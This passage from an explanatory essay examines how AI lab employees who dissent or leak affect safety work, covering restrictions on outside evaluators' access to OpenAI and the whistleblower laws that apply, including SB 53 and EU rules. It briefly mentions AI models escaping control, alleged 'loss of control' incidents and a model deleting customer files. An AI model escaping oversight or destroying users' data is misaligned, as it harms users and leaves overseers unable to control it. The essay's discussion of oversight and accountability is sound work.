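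Dissent is one cause of such restrictions, but probably not the main one. In August, before the dismissals, an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the engineers in one division to security work. Rivals want OpenAI's designs, and foreign governments may too. But each leak strengthens the case for secrecy, and a safety researcher who leaks a design weakens the argument that safety teams need to see designs early.

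Leadership also suffers when employees are afraid to speak up. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that account is right, leadership had the warning it needed and didn't act on it. If other employees decide that warning executives is too risky, leadership won't have the chance to act.

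### What safety work loses

On 12 September Altman promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and said it would give them "deep access" to its models and systems. This went well beyond what most companies allow, but it didn't match what Altman had promised.

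Mowshowitz sets out the limits on outside evaluators at OpenAI in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The engagements are short pilots, with six people from Apollo working inside OpenAI for four months and Transluce starting with six weeks. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI restricts which staff they may speak to. METR will study misbehaviour in one large training run, although it had proposed a broader survey. None of the four groups is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

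Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. This rule makes candid employees especially valuable, since they can tell evaluators where to look for independent evidence. Wang worries that staff will now be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". If they are, an evaluator with access to 10,000 records may miss the 20 important ones.

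The fired researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to restrict outside access, but the restrictions probably have other causes too. Balesni recalls that, in the week he left, evaluators were already negotiating over small improvements in access that fell far short of what Altman had promised. During the Hugging Face investigation, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders. Anthropic, which gave METR's staff "employee-like access" in October, also told its employees not to share model architectures with them, because of the risk of leaks.

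Acting against the company can also damage the reputation of safety staff. If executives come to see safety researchers as likely leakers, they may stop inviting them to the meetings in which the company decides how to train its next model. Researchers at other labs may be shut out too, since their executives follow the same news. But METR hired Greenblatt after OpenAI's investigators had reportedly named him as a suspect, so he kept the confidence of evaluators, though he may find it harder to win the confidence of the companies they evaluate.

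### Which costs does the dissenter cause?

If an employee leaks a model's design and a rival copies it, the leak itself caused the harm. If 50 colleagues who leaked nothing stop talking to evaluators because leadership won't say what the offence was, most of the resulting harm comes from leadership's response. A simple test is to ask which harms would remain if the company had responded fairly.

A fair company would investigate leaks and might dismiss someone, but it would publish its rules beforehand, give the accused a specific written charge and a chance to answer, and let someone outside the chain of command review the decision. Colleagues would then know what to avoid. OpenAI could still do much of this for the three researchers without publishing secrets, for example by letting an independent lawyer read the evidence and say whether it supported the dismissals.

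Acting against the company would have some drawbacks under even the fairest leadership. Executives will probably confide less in staff who have publicly embarrassed them. A petition takes up people's time and can divide a team that has to keep working together. Employees who press for a delay should count these as drawbacks of their own action, even when the delay is justified.

Employees also have to plan for foreseeable unfair responses. A researcher who knows that the company will respond to a public statement by closing the monitoring project can't ignore that just because leadership would be to blame. But if employees always give way when leadership would react badly, leaders benefit from a reputation for reacting badly. Colleagues and evaluators therefore have reason to deter retaliation, for instance by agreeing to all ask for a public explanation if the company removes any of them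 from a safety project.

### What the law protects

American employers can usually dismiss staff for any reason the law doesn't forbid, so whistleblowers depend on specific legal protections. Four are especially relevant to AI lab employees.

| Law | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem |
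| California's general whistleblower law | Employees in any job | A suspected violation of law | A public authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix it |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or public authorities; the public only under certain conditions |
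| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed in 2025 | Employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Superiors, regulators, law enforcement or Congress |

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The term means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, through a short list of causes such as biological weapons or a model escaping control. A model that deletes a customer's files won't normally qualify. But the law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A tester who shows that a company has misreported how well it monitors a model for such risks is therefore better protected than a colleague who thinks an honestly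 described launch is reckless.

If an employee sues under SB 53 and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers also have to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. A report to California's attorney general is more useful than it might have been a year ago, because his office already knows the subject. In November the state sued OpenAI, alleging about 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

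It isn't clear how much SB 53 would help the three researchers. The law doesn't list private evaluators such as METR or Redwood among the people to whom employees may disclose information, so this part of it may not protect Korbak if OpenAI dismissed him for what he told METR. That looks like a serious gap as outside evaluators take on more of the work of checking labs. Korbak might have a claim if OpenAI dismissed him for warning his superiors that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models, provided he reasonably believed that this created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

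The EU rules cover more kinds of people and, in limited cases, allow disclosure to the press. Employees must normally report to the authorities first, and can go public if the authorities don't take adequate action within the time limit. They may go straight to the public if they reasonably believe that the public interest is in imminent or manifest danger, or that the authorities would retaliate or probably do nothing. But the rules only protect people who report breaches of the law, so they don't cover someone who discloses a lawful decision because they think it's unwise. A researcher in San Francisco may be unable to rely on them, and Google DeepMind's staff in London are under British law.

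Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It hadn't become law by the start of December 2026, and it will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless it passes first. It would protect staff nationwide and cover dangers below SB 53's threshold. Employees of listed companies, including Anthropic since November, already have federal protection when they report suspected fraud against shareholders. That might protect an employee who reports a false safety claim made to investors.

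State whistleblower protection could also shrink. According to Wiblin, Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or undergo independent evaluations. After heavy criticism, the company promised to rewrite that part. If Congress removed those duties, SB 53's whistleblower clauses might survive, but employees would have fewer breaches to report.

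None of these laws gives general protection to a petition or a leak to a journalist. American labour law protects many employees who act together over pay or working conditions, even without a union, but it excludes supervisors, and a letter about military contracts or the pace of AI may have too little to do with working conditions to qualify. The researcher with two weeks until launch should therefore ask an independent lawyer, before acting, whether the law covers their job, the information and the intended recipient. A researcher who sends the same test results to the attorney general and to a reporter could be lawfully dismissed for telling the reporter, even if the disclosure to the attorney general is protected.

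Even an employee with a strong claim might wait two years for a court to award back pay or their old job, and by then the company will have launched the model and finished the investigation the employee was working on.
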